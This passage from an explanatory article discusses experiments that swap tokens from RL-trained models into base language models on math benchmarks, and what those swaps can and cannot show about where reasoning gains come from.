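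After the same opening, the researchers used the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed. This gave 14.7%, compared with 18.4% when they used the RL model's choices. Sharpening at those positions therefore explains only a small part of the later gain.

On one AIME 2025 problem, a swap led the hybrid to correct its answer. The task was to count pairs of integers that satisfy an equation, and the solutions fall into two families. The hybrid counted 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other, for a total of 118. The base model's first choice for the next token was a marker for a new heading, but the swap replaced it with the RL model's first choice, "Wait". The base model then wrote most of a check that found that one pair belonged to both families, and the response ended with the correct answer, 117. The base model alone had failed all 16 attempts at this problem.

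Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, at section headings that followed a formula, lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. "Wait" and similar words were a small part of what the RL model changed. In 38 successful hybrid responses to problems the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the swaps were paraphrases and other changes of wording. The researchers did not test these swaps one by one, so many may have had no effect.

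### What the swaps cannot show

In these experiments, the trained model reads the problem and all the text so far before each swap, so its tokens can bring in information that the base model lacks. Choosing among three options at 38 positions can convey up to 60 bits, and an AIME answer takes only 10. Nothing suggests that RL models encode answers in their token choices this way, but a small number of swaps does not by itself mean that the base model received little help.

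Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, swapped tokens from Qwen3-8B in thinking mode into the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B-Base. With about 13% of tokens from the larger model, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 13.0% to 52.4%, compared with 43.4% for the small model's own post-trained version. The gap over the post-trained version was larger on AIME 2024, at 32.5% against 9.2%. The larger model must have contributed ability that the small one did not show even after post-training, so recovering a gain with few swaps is not evidence that the base model already had the ability.

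The method also guarantees some recovery. *Sparse but Critical* proves that if a swap occurs wherever the per-token KL exceeds a threshold, the hybrid's KL from the RL model is at most the threshold times the average number of unswapped tokens. With a threshold of 0.001 nats and an average of 1,000 unswapped tokens, that limit is 1 nat. A low enough threshold must therefore reproduce the RL model's behaviour, so the informative result is how few swaps it takes. In the main experiment by Akgül and colleagues, both models always choose their most likely token. Replacing the token at every disagreement then reproduces the RL model's response word for word, which guarantees the identical accuracy they report.

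Finding where to swap tokens depends less on the trained model than choosing the replacements does. Akgül and colleagues used the RL model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2 nats, without checking whether the two models disagreed. This matched the RL model's accuracy in one of four model pairs and came close in another. The base model's uncertainty therefore identifies many of the important positions, but the RL model still supplied all the replacement tokens.

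Akgül and colleagues used no RL model and instead trained base models on the models' own attempts at 50 problems that they solved only some of the time. At high-entropy positions, the training raised the probability of tokens from correct attempts and lowered that of tokens from wrong ones. Elsewhere it kept the model close to its starting distribution. Qwen2.5-1.5B improved from 29.8% to 50.2% on MATH-500, slightly above two RL-trained versions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 70.6%, between two RL-trained versions at 65.6% and 73.2%. The base models produced all the training text, and the only outside information was which answers were correct. Compared with the swaps, this is better evidence that the base models could already produce much of the reasoning behind these gains, although part of the improvement could be format repair. The evidence does not extend to problems that a base model never solves,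 because the method leaves them out.
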